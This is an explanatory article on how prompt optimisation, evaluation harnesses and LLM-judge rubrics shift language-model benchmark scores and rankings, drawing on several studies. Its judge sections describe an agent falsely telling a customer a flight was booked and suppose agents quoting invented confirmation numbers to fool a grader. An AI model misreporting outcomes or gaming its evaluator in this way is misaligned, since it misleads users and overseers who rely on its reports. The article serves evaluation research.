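HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a widely used collection of benchmarks with public leaderboards. Its developers chose simple, generic prompts to encourage models that work without special wording. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) connected DSPy to HELM to see how much the results depend on that choice. They ran six models on seven benchmarks of reasoning, maths and medicine. Besides HELM's standard prompt, they tried DSPy's format with the same instruction, a version that also asks for step-by-step reasoning, and two optimisers, MIPROv2 and one that chooses only worked examples. Neither optimiser used the test questions. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

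| Model | HELM's standard prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

Better prompts raised every score and nearly halved the gap between the best and worst models, but the six models rank in the same order in all three columns.

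The order did change on five of the seven individual benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations from patients' notes, o3 Mini led Claude by 34.0 to 21.0 with the standard prompt, but Claude led by 35.3 to 34.7 when each model used its best prompt. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini to 6.5 points ahead. Other changes are too small to trust. On MMLU-Pro, Claude went from 0.8 points behind o3 Mini to 2.2 ahead, but each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Aali and colleagues also used each model's highest score on the test questions for these comparisons, so some changes of rank could be due to luck.

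Most of the improvement came from asking for step-by-step reasoning rather than from optimisation. Averaged over the six models, accuracy was 61.4 per cent with the plain DSPy prompt, 66.2 with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3 with the optimisers, which added more than ten times as many tokens to each prompt. o3 Mini, the one model that already reasoned before answering, gained the least. Many newer models also reason by default, so the gain from asking for it has probably shrunk.

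The choice of optimiser can also decide which model looks better. Gemini beat GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro by 75.3 to 68.7 with MIPROv2's prompts, but GPT-4o beat Gemini by 73.2 to 69.5 with GEPA's. The optimisers used only 35 training and 35 selection questions for MMLU-Pro, so chance could account for much of either result.

Sadjoli and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company SAP, found larger changes of rank. They used TextGrad, with GPT-4o as the optimiser model, to tune a prompt for each of five models from 2024, whose names they withhold. The eight datasets included five from the company's own work. To compare the rankings before and after, they used Kendall's tau. If $C$ pairs of models keep their order and $D$ pairs reverse it, then, ignoring ties,

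$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

A value of 1 means the ranking stayed the same, and −1 means it reversed completely. The average over the eight datasets was 0.23, so only about six in ten pairs kept their order.

Some of the changes behind this figure are large and real. One model's score for extracting data from delivery notes rose from 24.6 to 73.1 per cent, moving it past two of the other models. With the original prompt, it had often returned empty results. Another model rose from 66.4 to 96.8 per cent on a set of science questions. But the other four models scored between 94.8 and 97.4 per cent on those questions both before and after optimisation, and one of them fell from first place to fourth by getting eight more questions wrong out of 500.

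The results on several of the datasets are also weak evidence. On a business advice dataset, the best of the five models became the worst after optimisation, but the test had only 74 questions, and GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the answers. In a database task, the test set included the training examples. Three of the four columns of MMLU scores in the paper repeat the GSM8K scores, apparently by mistake. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each search only once, so we can't tell how much the rankings would change in a second run.

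Newer models changed rank less often in the chess experiments by Lesort and colleagues, who ran six optimisers three times on eight models. The optimiser SIMBA, which compares a model's successful and failed attempts, raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from 26.3 to 33.9 per cent. That put it above GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 31.7 and did not improve with any optimiser, and Muse Spark 1.2, which reached 32.7 at best. The other five models kept their order. Flash Lite's lead over Muse Spark is about as large as the variation between runs, and with GEPA's prompts it would have scored 27.0 and stayed behind both rivals. Still, with the original prompt it cost about a tenth as much per call as either of them, so matching their scores matters to a developer.

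Changing a prompt's wording can reorder models with similar scores, even without an optimisation search. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts, from generic to specific. Some models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking, but the top and bottom groups stayed the same. A model's score typically varied by only 0.034 between prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart.

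These studies suggest that optimising prompts often reorders models with similar scores but seldom turns a weak model into the best one. Scores rose most for models that had answered in the wrong format or had not been asked to reason. Such failures should count against a model if the test is for a team that will use the standard prompt unchanged, but not if the team will fix the prompt first.

### Optimising the prompt for only one model

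Comparing two models is misleading if only one has an optimised prompt. Qwen3 4B scored 65.4 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, with a plain prompt and 78.8 with one optimised by MIPROv2. Aali and colleagues note that this is slightly higher than the 78.4 on HELM's public leaderboard for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. But DeepSeek-R1's prompt was not optimised, so the scores are not evidence that Qwen3 follows instructions better.

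Some leaderboards are easy to exploit by tuning prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Developers who submit a model can specify its prompts. Giving one model its best prompt while the rest kept their defaults was enough to change the ranking. A developer could do this without intending to cheat, just by tuning the prompt before submitting.

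### The same model in two harnesses

The software around a model can matter even more than its prompt. One example is ARC-AGI-3, the set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same private games, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. During a game, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work.

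| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is large at every setting. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning.

ARC Prize reports separate, labelled results for two harnesses. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness tests how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. Changing the harness is not prompt optimisation, because no search rewrote the instructions to increase the score, but it raises the same question of validity.

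According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, compared scores from different harnesses. They set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra's lead is still very large on the same harness, but the published comparison credited the model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. Sol also benefits from such software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one setting that retains the model's reasoning and another that condenses its conversations.

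### Optimising the judge

When an LLM judge grades a benchmark, the judge's prompt is part of the measurement. A search can optimise that prompt too, as Wahi's did for the code-quality judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RubricForge. The method aims to reduce over-crediting, in which a judge passes an agent that sounds successful but has failed.

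RubricForge's main test used τ-bench, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers. A program checks the final state of a database to decide whether the agent succeeded. RubricForge starts from a generic rubric and has the judge grade past runs whose outcomes are known. GEPA's optimiser model reads the runs that the judge got wrong and their true outcomes, then rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. RubricForge keeps the rubric that leads the judge to match the most outcomes on 26 selection runs. The judge then uses that rubric without access to the database.

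The final rubric has five criteria, including whether the agent completed the request and whether its tools ran without errors. In one held-out run, the booking tool reported that the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer the flight was booked. The judge passed this run with the generic rubric and failed it with the final one.

| Verdicts on 62 held-out runs | Generic rubric | RubricForge |
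|---|---|---|
| Failed runs wrongly passed (of 52) | 9 | 6 |
| Successful runs wrongly failed (of 10) | 8 | 8 |
| All runs judged correctly (of 62) | 45 | 48 |

The new judge over-credited six runs, down from nine. That is a reduction of one third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as over-crediting about half as often. The two judges disagreed on only three runs, too few for a statistically significant difference even though the new rubric was right on all three. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, wrongly passed runs fell only from 23 to 22 of 47.

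The judge was poor with either rubric. Only two of the eight runs it passed with the new rubric had succeeded. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have been right 52 times out of 62, without over-crediting any. The actual judge's poor performance may be due more to the model than to the method, since Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, served as both agent and judge.

Changing the rubric also changes the benchmark. On the same 62 agent runs, the generic judge would count 11 successes and the new judge 8. The true number is 10, and the generic judge came closer because its false passes and false failures almost cancelled out. A rubric that is better at catching individual failures can therefore give a worse estimate of the overall success rate, and scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

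Quinn and colleagues argue that basing the rubric on real outcomes helps it resist Goodhart's law. Their experiments do not test this, because none of the runs came from agents optimised to satisfy this judge. Suppose a judge passes any failed run in which the agent quotes an invented confirmation number, and agents do this in 1 in 100 failed runs. A test on 52 failed runs would probably contain no example, and the fault would hardly affect the judge's agreement with the true outcomes. But a prompt search could add "Always quote a confirmation number" to the agent's prompt, and the judge would then pass every failed run.

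A search selects for outputs that score well, regardless of how often they normally occur, and these can include outputs too rare to have appeared in the judge's test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges of harmful content performed close to chance in adversarial settings, much worse than earlier work had suggested. To test RubricForge's robustness, researchers would have to optimise an agent's prompt against the new judge, then check the winning agent's runs against the database.

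The judge also affects which prompts a search produces. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), prompts tuned for a lenient judge did better with a strict judge than prompts tuned for a strict judge did with a lenient one. The paper recommends that benchmark developers document their judges' characteristics, which would at least let readers see when two scores come from different judges.

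### Matching the prompt to the question

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in an announcement, *New Report*, that common ways of reporting benchmark results may "conflate different notions of system performance". A single score is often used to answer three questions that call for different prompts.

| Question | Prompts to use | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the model typically perform? | Several ordinary prompts, chosen before scoring | The average and the range across prompts |
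| How well can it perform? | The result of a search for that model | The held-out score, the search budget, the final prompt and the harness |
| Which model is better? | The same prompts, or an equal search, for every model | The differences between models, their uncertainty, and whether the order survives other prompts |

Typical performance is what people get from a model without tuning anything. To measure it, an evaluator should use prompts similar to what those people would write, and keep the ones that do badly. Aali and colleagues recommend that public leaderboards show results for several prompts, so readers can see how much a conclusion depends on the wording.

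The best achievable performance matters to a developer who plans to tune the prompt, and to a safety evaluator who needs to know whether a model could do something dangerous. Evaluators call the attempt to find it "capability elicitation", and NAAIMES (2026), an international network concerned with AI measurement, offers specific guidance on it. Even a held-out score reflects only what one search found. On Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, GEPA reached a chess score of 27.0 per cent, almost 7 points below SIMBA's, so anyone who had tried only GEPA would have underestimated what the model could do.

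A ranking should use the same rule to choose prompts for every model, and the right rule depends on the decision. Suppose model X scores 70 with a shop's current prompt and 84 after a search, while model Y scores 76 and 80. The shop should choose Y if it intends to keep its prompt and X if it has the budget to run the search. If the comparison uses optimised prompts, each model should get the same budget and several searches. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changes with evaluation conditions, especially on small budgets, so a single search may by chance leave one model with a worse prompt.

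Evaluators should also keep the result for each question, because an average can hide many changes in individual answers. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that optimising prompts for a legal task on hearsay evidence changed the number of correct answers by only one out of 49, although 13 to 17 answers switched between right and wrong. Some of these switches may be random, and an evaluator can estimate how many by running the original prompt twice.
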